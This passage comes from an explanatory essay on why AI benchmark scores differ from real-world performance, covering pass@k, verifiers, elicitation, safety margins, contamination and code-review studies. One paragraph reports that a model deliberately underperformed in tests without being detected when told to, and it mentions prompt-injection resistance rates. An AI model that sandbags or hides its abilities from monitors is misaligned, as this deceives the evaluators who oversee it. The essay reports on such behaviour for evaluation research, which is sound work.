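Safety tests use both measures, since an attacker succeeds whenever the defender fails. In some of OpenAI's tests, an attacker gets a fixed number of attempts to make Astra give harmful help, and Astra passes only if none succeeds. Another test covers *prompt injection*, in which text in a web page or document is meant to redirect the model. Astra resisted an average of 99.79% of attempts in this test, up from 96.23%. If attempts were independent, an attacker making 100 of them would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once at the earlier rate and a 19%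 chance at the new rate.

### Who can pick the right answer

A tester who asks an AI system for five repairs to a booking program can count the task as solved if any of them matches an answer key or passes automatic checks. A user has to choose which repair to keep, and for that needs a *verifier*, a person or program that can tell a correct output from a wrong one. If 80% of the system's repairs are correct, a user without a verifier can only pick one of the five at random, which gives the same 80% chance of a good repair as asking for just one.

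A high pass@k may not require any ability. Someone who guesses at random on a four-option multiple-choice question has a 76% chance of being right at least once in five independent tries.

Some users have a good verifier. A programmer may have thorough tests for the booking program, and a mathematician can use a proof checker. A tenant who asks for a letter about a legal dispute, however, has to read all five drafts and may not know enough law to choose between them.

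An imperfect verifier limits what repeated attempts can achieve. Suppose a model is right 20% of the time, and the verifier accepts every right answer but also a quarter of the wrong ones. The user keeps asking until the verifier accepts an answer. Out of 100 answers, it would accept 20 right ones and 20 wrong ones. The user therefore gets a right answer only half the time, however many attempts the model makes, even though the model's pass@20 is 99%.

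When answers are easy to compare, as with a number or a date, a user without a verifier can take the most common one. If each of five answers has an independent 80% chance of being right, at least three will be right 94% of the time. That is better than a single attempt but well below the 99.97% chance that at least one of the five is right. Taking the most common answer also doesn't help with a question on which the model makes the same mistake every time.

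### Agents that succeed only sometimes

Pass^k is more relevant for an agent that handles refunds without anyone checking each one. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on tasks from two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve searching the web and working with files, and τ-bench simulates airline customer service. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the rest.

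The researchers ran each model on every task five times. They turned off the deliberate randomness in how models choose words where they could, but results still varied because small differences in how the hardware carries out calculations can change an answer. METR had also found large differences between identical runs. In the new study, agents that could solve a task often failed to do so consistently, so pass@k was much higher than pass^k. The researchers concluded that accuracy had risen rapidly over two years while reliability had improved only a little, with moderate progress on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA.

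Part of that conclusion depends on how the researchers measured consistency. If a model succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its consistency score is (2p − 1)². A model that succeeds or fails on all five of five attempts scores 1, while one that succeeds on three scores 0.04. A model that improves from never solving a task to solving it three times in five therefore falls from 1 to 0.04 in consistency, although any user would prefer the improved model. The researchers chose this measure to separate reliability from capability.

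They also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggested that larger models have more ways to approach a task. Another possible explanation is that smaller models fail more tasks on every attempt, which also counts as consistency. For someone deciding whether to rely on an agent, the share of tasks it solves on every attempt is easier to interpret than the consistency score, and it can rise while that score stays flat.

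The researchers also reworded the instructions for each task in five ways without changing their meaning. Asking to "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription" shouldn't matter, but some models became noticeably less accurate with new wordings. Most models coped better with technical faults, such as a tool that failed to respond. This matters for elicitation because a tester who has searched for the best wording reports a score that a user who words the request differently may not get.

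Some evaluators have begun to turn these findings into rules. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) calls for repeated runs, with more where mistakes do more harm. It also calls for testers to set minimum acceptable results beforehand, so a firm can't choose the pass mark after seeing the scores. The profile keeps success, consistency and rule-breaking separate, so an agent can't make up for forbidden payments by completing more tasks.

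### The settings behind a headline score

Fable 5.1 scored 56% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks that models carry out through a command line, such as simulating a physical system. Anthropic's system card gives the settings behind this figure:

- The model ran at maximum effort, the setting at which it reasons the most.
- It worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming, in a stripped-down mode.
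- This version of the test had longer time limits than earlier versions, and a few tasks had more memory and processing power.
- The score is the average over 15 attempts at each task.

A paying customer can use Claude Code, but may choose a lower effort setting to save time and money, and may give the model less time or a slower computer. The score is also an average success rate rather than the best of 15 attempts, so it resembles the mean speed of practised typists in a quiet room. A customer with the same settings and a good way to check the results could beat that average by retrying failed attempts.

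Safeguards may also lower the score. Mythos 5.1 has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but scored 61% on the same test. The 5-point difference is about twice its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance.

An average can hide a wide range of results. FrontierSWE v2 has 34 very long programming tasks, and the strongest models often work on each for close to 20 hours. Fable 5.1 averaged 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it scored above 0.8 in 38% of its attempts and failed outright in 5%. A customer who pays for one attempt could get any of these results.

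More effort doesn't always produce a higher score. On FrontierCode, a benchmark based on real changes to public software projects, Fable 5.1 did best at medium effort, with 63.6% on one version of the test. At higher effort, it solved more of the problems but sometimes made small, unrequested changes, such as adding a comment in another file. The benchmark counts any such change as a failure, even if it is helpful.

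Anthropic found that telling the model to be brief reduced the unwanted changes, but it reported the score without that instruction. Even a developer's headline score may therefore be lower than the best score it knows how to get. Faulty marking can also lower scores. On another benchmark, DeepSWE, Anthropic found that hidden tests written for one solution rejected others that were just as good.

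For the newer Fable 5.2, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page similarly says that scores show each model at its highest available effort unless otherwise noted. Running a model this way can be slow and expensive. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) relays figures from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Fable 5.2 led the company's index with a score of 65, but took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. Anthropic recommends a cheaper model, Claude Opus 5.5, as the starting point for most everyday work.

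Users may also get an answer from an older model, which often responds when Fable's safeguards flag a question about biology or cybersecurity. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how this complicated testing of an earlier version, Fable 5. In Anthropic's apps, another model answered flagged questions, and testers had to search separate logs to find out when. Through the programming interface, which most testers used, Fable 5 refused flagged questions, and testers could either count a failure or send the question to the other model. Including the other model's answers makes the score a better measure of what customers get but a worse measure of Fable 5's capability.

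### Why an elicited score isn't a ceiling

Success in a fair test shows that a model can repair the booking program, but a model that fails might still have succeeded with a better prompt or another tool. An elicited score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, even though it often exceeds what typical users obtain. It is the best result that one team achieved with the time and methods it had, whereas the calculated typing ceilings were meant as upper limits.

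Even the lower bound can be wrong, because the model may have seen the answers in training or the marking may be faulty. OpenAI corrected some of Astra's health scores 19 days after publishing them because it had set up the tests wrongly. Under METR's guidelines, testers fix failures that they consider easy to avoid. METR acknowledges that they will overestimate the model if they mistake a real weakness for one of these failures.

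Davidson and colleagues reviewed how much models improve through tools, prompting methods, scaffolds, selection among several answers and better training data. To compare these methods, they asked how much more computing power in the original training would have produced the same improvement. If a new prompt raises a score from 50% to 60%, and training with five times the computing power would have done the same, the prompt is worth a factor of five. Most of the methods they surveyed were worth more than a factor of five, and some more than 20. AISI gives a similar range.

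These numbers come from a review of published results rather than new experiments, and researchers are more likely to publish methods that work. According to Epoch AI's summary of the paper, most methods added nothing to the cost of running the model, but some increased it by up to about 100 times.

METR compared agents built on several versions of GPT-4, from the raw model to an update released in June 2023. OpenAI's additional training raised performance by 26 percentage points, about as much as the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, according to a summary by PulseAugur, a website that condenses AI research. METR's attempts to raise performance further with better prompts and tools produced smaller gains that were not statistically significant.

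That suggests it is hard to add much to a model that its developer has already trained well. But METR thought that others could probably do significantly better, especially with access to the weights. It also warned that its tasks might have been unusually well matched to GPT-4's abilities, which would exaggerate the effect of any improvement. Since part of OpenAI's additional training took place before it released GPT-4, the 26 points do not measure improvement after release.

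Falling costs can raise the best result that users can obtain, even if the success rate per attempt stays the same. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 matches or exceeds Fable 5 on programming benchmarks at about half the cost per task. Suppose a user has a verifier that identifies successful attempts, and can afford five independent attempts with a model that succeeds 20% of the time. The chance of at least one success is 67%. If the cost halves, the same money buys ten attempts, and the chance rises to 89%.

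A model may also perform below its ability on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform in tests, Astra did so without being detected. This doesn't show that Astra sandbags without instruction. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored Mythos 5.1 in internal use, although monitoring can't rule out undetected sandbagging. A low score is an even less reliable measure of a model's ability if the model recognises that it is being tested.

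### How evaluators set a safety margin

Evaluators add a safety margin because capabilities can rise after a test. Under METR's protocol, evaluators should adjust a model's score for later improvements before comparing it with the level at which precautions become necessary. If a developer plans to publish the weights, for example, the adjustment should cover the fine-tuning that other people might do. Epoch AI likewise recommends a "safety buffer", which means restricting capabilities before they are expected to become dangerous.

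Whether a margin is large enough depends on the scale of the score. METR sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person. The first covers 1 to 4 minutes, the second 4 to 16 minutes, and so on up to 256 hours. METR adds up the model's success rates on all levels to get a number L, and converts it into a task length:

H = 4^L / 60 hours

One of METR's examples has success rates of 100, 94, 80, 50 and 10% on the first five levels and 0% on the other two, giving an L of 3.34 and an H of 1.7 hours. If later elicitation added 10 percentage points on each of five levels, L would rise by 0.5 and H would double. Fairly small gains in success rates can therefore eliminate a margin that seems large in hours.

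METR said in 2024 that it had no general rule for turning scores into precautions that it felt able to defend, and offered only what it called a very conservative bound. It thought that a risk of catastrophe above 0.1% was unlikely if H was below one hour, even if the developer scaled the model up by a factor of four. The bound rests on METR's judgement and is little help with current models. Fable 5.1 gets more than half marks on FrontierSWE, a benchmark that includes tasks that would take a person far longer than an hour, such as translating a large physics program into another programming language.

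Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* proposes comparing the testers with the adversaries they stand in for. If the testers are more capable, elicitation puts an upper bound on the risk. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the lone terrorists who might misuse a model, and each contractor is likely to be more skilled. But the team can't match everyone who would experiment with a model whose weights anyone can download.

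This reasoning applies while the model and the software around it stay the same. Redwood suggests that developers who keep their software secure can treat a changing system as a series of fixed ones and assess each in turn. The margin then has to cover only improvements until the next assessment. A developer that has published its weights can't take them back if the next assessment goes badly, so it would need a much larger margin from the start.

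Developers can also add the margin to the safeguards instead of the score. Anthropic judged, without being certain, that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, and it released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. For cybersecurity, it chose a wider margin than before because the model had become more capable. With this approach, developers don't have to guess how much future elicitation will raise the score, but Anthropic expects its filters to keep blocking some harmless requests from legitimate users.

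## Whether the comparison between keyboards and AI systems holds

The keyboard studies suggest an argument for distrusting AI test scores:

1. Figures from ideal conditions overstate how well people type in daily life.
2. The ideal conditions cause the overstatement.
3. AI evaluations share those conditions.
4. So AI test scores overstate field performance.

As with any analogy, the conclusion could be false even if all the premises were true, because AI systems may differ from keyboards in some other way that matters. The conclusion also concerns only the level of performance, not the ranking of systems.

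The typing evidence is a weak basis for the comparison. It supports the claim that tests overstate accuracy in real use, though researchers couldn't always tell errors from slang. It supports the same claim about speed only in some cases. When long pauses were excluded, people typing with two thumbs were almost as fast in daily life as in an online copying test, and the blind typists were faster in daily life than in the laboratory.

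Ideal test conditions cause part of the gap between test performance and real use. People type more slowly when they walk, can't see the keys or have to think of what to write. Another part comes from what researchers count. The same blind typists wrote at 5.4 or 2.2 words per minute in one week, depending on whether researchers counted long pauses. AI scores also depend on what is counted. For example, a developer may count programs that pass automatic checks, while a company counts those its staff accept.

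### Do AI tests share the conditions of typing tests?

A typist in a copying test doesn't have to decide what to write. De Vries, Bahdanau and Manning (2020) point out in *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* that the same was true of some of the people who supplied requests for AI tests. One example is MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about booking hotels and restaurants. Its makers told participants what to ask for, such as a restaurant in the south that serves Chinese food. One participant typed "I need a place to dine at in the south that serves chinese", where most people would probably say "Chinese restaurant". Writing requests from such instructions is close to transcription, and it gives the system a more complete request than most customers would write.

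Many AI tests use tasks that nobody would bring to a computer. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% used only tasks that researchers had constructed, such as questions about what the people in an invented conversation believe. The review ends with conferences held in 2024, but in August 2026 Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* still described most benchmarking as relatively narrow in scope, with a few exceptions, such as a real café run by an AI agent.

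The comparison is weaker for practice. Seven hours of training improve only the typist who did them, and a phone maker can't supply that skill with the phone, whereas a good prompt is easy to copy. A company can have a specialist write one and build it into the program that all its staff use, so the tester's advantage may disappear in a well-made product. The advantage remains when people type their own requests into a chat window.

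Because an AI model doesn't have to attend to its surroundings, the nearest counterpart to testing a keyboard in a quiet room is testing a model on clean input. De Vries and colleagues describe a benchmark of questions about photographs, written by sighted people who were told to "stump this smart robot". A later project collected questions from blind people about pictures they had taken on their phones. These questions were often conversational and sometimes incomplete, 21% required reading text in the picture, and many were unanswerable because the picture was so poor. The models of the time performed poorly on them.

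Even an identical question can get a worse answer in a chat app than through the programming interface, or API, that testers often use. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) put the same questions from nine benchmarks to seven systems through both the API and the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini apps. Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. Repeated runs also agreed slightly more often through the API, 96.9% of the time compared with 94.8% in the apps.

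The cause of the gap in accuracy is unclear. Chat apps add hidden instructions to each request, but the gap hardly changed when the researchers added approximate copies of these to their API requests. They also couldn't confirm that each company ran exactly the same model in its app and its API. The 3.4-point gap reflects only the change between API and chat app. Every question was a clear test question in a new chat with memory switched off, whereas a real user may ask something vague after an hour of conversation about something else.

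Keyboard tests and AI benchmarks are most alike in how they are graded. Software marks a copying test by comparing the typed text with the given phrase, and 81.3% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed relied at least partly on exact matches with a stored answer. Exact matching works for a sum but not for a letter of apology. It also ignores the size of a mistake, so a refund that is £1 too high counts the same as one that is £10,000 too high. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) raises this problem with pass/fail scoring.

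Tests of conversation have often been lenient in another way. According to de Vries and colleagues, testers commonly mark each reply as if the conversation so far had matched a recorded example. If the system gets the date of a booking wrong, the test continues as if it had got the date right. A typing test would be similarly lenient if someone corrected each wrong word before the typist went on and nobody counted the time the corrections took.

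Automatic grading can also make a score too low. SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks with which many developers reported progress, has tests that reject working solutions, just as a spellchecker can count "yeaaaah" as an error. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends that developers stop relying on it. OpenAI reviewed the tasks that models often failed, about 27.6% of the total, and found faulty tests in at least 59.4% of them, or at least 16% of the whole set. The top score at the time was 80.9%, so faulty tests might explain most of the remaining failures.

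### A person with a device, or a model alone

A typing test always measures a person and a keyboard together, whereas many AI tests measure the model alone, even if people will use it to do their work. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, tested models both with people and alone. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did short professional tasks, either unaided or with one of 13 language models, and experts graded the results out of 7. For tasks that consisted of analysis and writing, the experts also graded answers that the models produced alone.

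| | Model alone | Person with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker models | 3.3–3.7 | about 4.3 |
| Strongest models | 5–6 | about 4.3 |

People without a model averaged 3.5. They did better with any model, but no better with a strong one than with a weak one. Someone who had seen only the grades the models earned working without people would have expected the strongest models to help people most.

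Merali suggests that people stop once they reach a fixed standard. That is possible, but a grade of 5 or more doubled their pay, so they had a good reason to aim higher. They may instead have described the task badly to the model, or replaced good passages with worse ones of their own. Newer models did save time, about 8% for each year of progress across all the tasks. These are laboratory figures from paid tasks that took an average of 26 minutes in a text-only chat.

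When an AI system works alone in both testing and real use, no user can make its answer worse. It can also start the same task a hundred times with no memory of earlier attempts, while a typist who copied one phrase a hundred times would get faster. This is why AI testers can report how often a system succeeds on all five of five attempts, a figure that typing studies don't have.

### Training towards the test

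A keyboard maker could cheat by training its autocorrect on the 500 phrases of the standard copying test. AI developers can do something similar by accident, because they train models on web text, which includes many published tests. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers deliberately put test questions into training data. The models memorised the questions and used them when tested, although enough further training on other text could weaken or even reverse the effect.

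Recent models show signs of this outside experiments. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some base models, which have had only the first and largest stage of training, reproduce complete test questions and reference answers without being shown them during the test. It also describes a music task with hidden checks that required four vocal ranges. When the researchers prompted Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges, although the instructions didn't contain them. This case is weaker evidence, because textbooks give standard vocal ranges and the model may have known them already.

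Developers can also train towards a test without having its answers. The same paper cites MaxxBench, on which models do well at familiar benchmark tasks but much worse after small changes to the requirements or the starting code. Microsoft (2026) argues on its developer blog that training concentrates on tasks like those in SWE-bench, where the task is to fix a reported problem in an existing program. A company may instead want a new feature that uses three of its own internal libraries. Microsoft concludes that benchmark scores rise faster than real results. This is plausible, but Microsoft explains why it would happen without measuring whether it does.

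A ranking of models is also unreliable if some have had more practice at the type of task than others. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) builds on a remedy called *train-before-test*, in which testers train every model on the type of task before comparing them. Keyboard researchers face the same problem when they compare a group that has practised for 25 hours with one that has practised for ten.

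If a better prompt or a longer time limit raises a score, a user who copies those conditions can expect a similar benefit. Leakage raises scores through memorised answers, which help only users whose problems happen to be in the test. This is a reason to think that AI scores overstate field performance, but the keyboard studies provide no evidence about leakage.

### Moving targets and limits

A typing speed measured on a Dell keyboard in 2005 still applied to that keyboard years later. AI studies go out of date much faster. Wang and colleagues collected their data between March and May 2026, from systems that included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. By the end of the year, OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic to Claude Opus 5.5. The 3.4-point gap that Wang and colleagues found can predict the gap for newer systems only if such gaps stay about the same from one model to the next,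 which can't be learned from a single study.

The argument that test scores overstate performance in real use is also of limited use to safety evaluators, who worry more about scores that are too low. A score could be too low, for example, if a model can improve at a task with repeated attempts after its release. Epoch AI warns that tests before release would then not show the upper limit of what the model can do. It checks for this by having models play a long board game repeatedly, and by August 2026 it had found little or no improvement.

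### From ecological validity to predictive validity

Even before chatbots became common, AI researchers asked whether benchmarks resembled real use. In 2020, de Vries and colleagues wrote about systems that had to learn each task, such as booking flights or searching databases, from examples. They wanted researchers to start with people who need help with a task, record them talking to a hidden human playing the machine, train a system on those conversations, and have people from the same group judge it. Today's general models can do many tasks without such training, so the advice about collecting training data matters less, but the advice to have the intended users judge the system still applies. *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks* (2025) follows it by designing tests with journalists.

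Resemblance is only a reason to expect a good prediction. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out what else is necessary:

M(F) ∧ A → I

Here M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for additional assumptions, and I for the conclusion someone wants to draw. The scores support the conclusion only if the assumptions hold, so researchers should state the assumptions, look for evidence for and against them, and narrow the conclusion if the evidence is weak.

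An insurer can estimate how often a model will answer complaints acceptably by testing it on a large enough random sample of the complaints it receives, provided the model hasn't trained on them. If the sample contains 500 complaints and staff accept 80% of the model's replies, the insurer can expect an acceptance rate between about 76 and 84% on similar complaints. Brunswik called this kind of sampling representative design. A copying test lacks it because the phrases aren't a random sample of the typist's own messages. A public AI benchmark lacks it too, and the model may also have trained on the questions.

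Scores may still be useful for choosing between models. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* gives the example of ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising what is in a picture. When researchers trained the same model designs on a very different collection of pictures, the designs ranked in the same order, although accuracy figures generally don't carry over between collections. According to the essay, rankings are less certain to hold for language models, because their training has prepared them unequally for the tests. Many benchmarks also combine scores from different tasks into one ranking, and adding a weak model can then change the order of the top models.

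Language models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 versions and settings of leading models that had scores on all twelve benchmarks studied. The average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79, and those that imitate paid work correlated with academic tests almost as strongly as with one another. The correlations are high partly because newer models do better at everything. But all twelve benchmarks are tests, so the correlations between them can't show that any of them predicts results at work.

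Siddiqui and Perera (2026), in *RehearsalBench*, come closer to testing that. They had models forecast the effects of changes at simulated bank call centres, such as adding evening staff, and then the effects of 33 real changes at anonymised organisations. The models ranked very similarly on the two tasks, but they were poor at judging the size of effects. In the simulation, they overestimated how many extra repeat calls an AI voice agent would cause by a factor of about five. Since the simulation rests partly on assumed effects, that factor may not apply to real call centres. The models also chose plans, but the researchers scored these only in the simulation, so the study doesn't show whether a real call centre would do better by following a model's advice.

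Other evidence for rankings is mixed. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) finds that scores on common-sense tests predict performance on related language tasks unevenly. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, systems' rankings through the API and in the apps had an average correlation of only 0.52. The correlation was 0.96 on a benchmark where scores ran from about 12 to 63%, but 0.11 on one where they ran from about 92 to 96%. A large lead in a test is therefore much better evidence of a lead in real use than a small one. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging AI agents by how well their rank in a test predicts their rank outside it, instead of by their average score.

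### Three expectations

The keyboard studies suggest asking which conditions differ between the test and real use, and whether each difference is likely to raise or lower the score. They don't justify taking a fixed percentage off every AI score.

The gap between test performance and real use should be large where a person has to describe the task to the model and relay or use its answer, because information can be lost at either step. It should also be large where graders miss something that matters to users, such as whether other programmers can understand a program that passes every test. This expectation would be wrong if people using a strong model usually did as well as the model alone, or if users accepted nearly everything graders passed.

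The gap between test performance and performance in real use should be small where the task and the check are the same in both settings. A mathematician who gives a model a precisely stated theorem and runs the result through a proof checker does almost exactly what a tester does. A large gap in this case would suggest that answers had leaked or that the test problems were easier than the mathematician's own.

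An AI system should perform better in real use than in a test when real use allows more attempts, more time or better tools. If a test gives a model one hour and one attempt, a company that can recognise a correct result and lets the model keep trying overnight should get more correct results than expected from the score. If the company doesn't, even though its problems are no harder than those in the test, the model is probably repeating the same mistakes.

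## Software and freelance work: from passed tests to accepted results

A fix to a program is of no use until it reaches the program's users. In most projects, a developer writes the change, runs automatic tests on it and submits it as a *pull request*, a proposal to add it to the shared code. A *maintainer*, one of the people who decide what goes into that code, reviews the proposal and either asks for corrections or *merges* (adds) the change. Later the project releases a new version, which users may or may not install.

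Most programming benchmarks judge solutions only by automatic tests. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 problems that developers of public projects have already solved. Epoch AI explains that a model gets a description of the problem and the code from before the repair. Nobody reads the model's code afterwards, but the testers run one set of tests to check that the problem is gone and another to check that everything else still works.

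### What reviewers reject

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares automatic tests with human review on 18 tasks from two large public projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. METR gave the tasks to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without showing it the tests. The agent's solutions passed the tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the solutions and judged that none was fit to merge as it stood.

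Only 4 of those 15 had passed the tests. One of the four had a fault in its main function that the tests had missed. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, which these projects expect with every change, and three lacked proper documentation.

METR estimated that a person could finish a solution that had passed the tests in 26 minutes on average, about a third of the 1.3 hours the whole job had taken. The agent might therefore have saved most of the work, even though its acceptance rate was zero. The estimate is rough, because it rests on four solutions and on the judgement of people who don't maintain the projects. Both projects have high standards, and a small firm might accept the same code for an internal tool.

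In a larger study by METR (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI solutions to 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified itself. The solutions came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR mixed in 47 human solutions that the projects had merged, and didn't tell the maintainers who had written each solution.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human solutions, so METR reported each model's acceptance rate as a share of that 68%. If 70 of a model's 100 solutions pass the tests and the maintainers accept 32, the adjusted acceptance rate is 32/68, or 47%, which is 23 points below the test score. The average gap in the study was 24 points, or 35 without the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests.

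The adjustment is uncertain because it is based on 47 human solutions. The true acceptance rate could easily be anywhere from about 55 to 81%, which would put the gap in the example above anywhere from 12 to about 30 points. The gap also varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, so a developer could not have used one project's correction for another.

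Some rejected solutions were just untidy, but others broke another part of the program or failed to solve the problem. The models were at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments on it. However, METR also helped the models by telling the maintainers to overlook missing tests. METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the problems and doesn't treat the result as a limit on what the models can do.

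METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any solution that failed the automatic tests. In a small check, it found an exception on one of 27 problems, but OpenAI found faulty tests much more often when it audited the benchmark. If maintainers would accept many of the solutions that such tests reject, the real gap is smaller than METR's figure.

### How long a task a model can finish

METR is best known for converting test results into a *time horizon*, the length of task at which a model succeeds half of the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs, so the model's own speed does not affect it. For example, a model that solves nearly all ten-minute tasks, half of two-hour tasks and hardly any day-long tasks has a time horizon of two hours.

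METR calculated time horizons for the five models in the maintainer study twice, once from the automatic tests and once from the maintainers' decisions.

| Model | Horizon by automatic tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min |

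The best model's horizon is about six times as long by the tests as by the maintainers' decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks first on both measures, but GPT-5 falls from second by the tests to joint last by the maintainers' decisions, and METR found its code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models. The maintainers' figures are only rough, because SWE-bench has few very short or very long tasks and METR had to extrapolate to get such low values.

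Time horizons have become harder to measure as models have improved. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model solved nearly all the tasks. Few of them were very long, and for many of those METR had only guessed how long a person would take.

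The same proportional increase in human time can also add very different amounts of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, that does not necessarily mean ability is rising at a steady pace.

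The more serious limit concerns messy work, where no program can check whether the result is good. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models kept improving quickly on tasks that a computer can check.

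Companies' own records also suggest a large gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimated METR horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal research work. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

Naam calculated these ratios using horizons that were extrapolated from scores on other benchmarks, not measured by METR, so part of the gap may be conversion error. The companies may also count success differently. Still, a factor of 33 is too large to ignore, and it is consistent with the maintainers' decisions.

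### Whether developers work faster

All of these tests measure a model working alone, although most developers work with one. In an early experiment, Peng and colleagues (2023) asked programmers to write a very basic web server. Those who could use GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as people type, finished in 56% less time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) points out that this task is unlike most software work. The participants could see the tests their program had to pass, and the AI system had probably been trained on many similar programs.

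*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) studied the same kind of tool in ordinary work. Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company gave the tool to randomly selected developers. Across the three experiments, which included 4,867 developers, access to the tool raised the number of completed tasks by 26% (95% confidence interval about 6% to 46%).

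To compare the two results, we can convert the time saved into tasks completed. Someone who needs 56% less time per task can do 2.27 times as many tasks, an increase of 127%. The gain implied by the laboratory experiment is therefore about five times as large as the one in the companies. The difference is partly because developers also spend time in meetings, reading code and waiting for colleagues, and because some people who were offered the tool may hardly have used it.

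The number of completed tasks is an imperfect measure, because a developer can split one task into two. METR avoided this problem in the randomised trial that Becker and colleagues describe. Sixteen developers listed real tasks from public projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI before METR decided at random whether they could use AI for it. They completed 246 tasks, and when they used AI, it was mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

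The developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and outside experts forecast reductions of 38% and 39%. AI actually increased the time by 19%, but afterwards the developers believed it had reduced their time by 20%.

The developers' forecasts of how long tasks would take had a correlation of about .6 with the actual times, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would be long. But they were wrong about what AI contributed, which makes surveys in which developers report how much faster AI makes them weak evidence.

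Screen recordings show that when the developers could use AI, they spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Like word prediction on a phone, AI help that people have to check can take more time than it saves.

The result applies to an unusual group of developers who knew their projects extremely well. Those projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards. Becker and colleagues found that developers slowed down more on the tasks they knew best. The same tools might well have sped up someone starting a small program from scratch.

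### Why the follow-up is hard to interpret

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports results for more than 800 tasks but describes them as unreliable.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2 to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 of the same developers | −18% | −38 to +9% |
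| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15 to +9% |

By then, many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, and some refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave them less reason to take part. Of those who did, 30 to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

Suppose AI makes no difference to four of a developer's tasks but cuts the time for a fifth task from 20 hours to 2. If the developer submits only the first four, the study will find that AI has no effect. One participant described doing almost exactly this. Another finished none of the tasks for which METR had disallowed AI.

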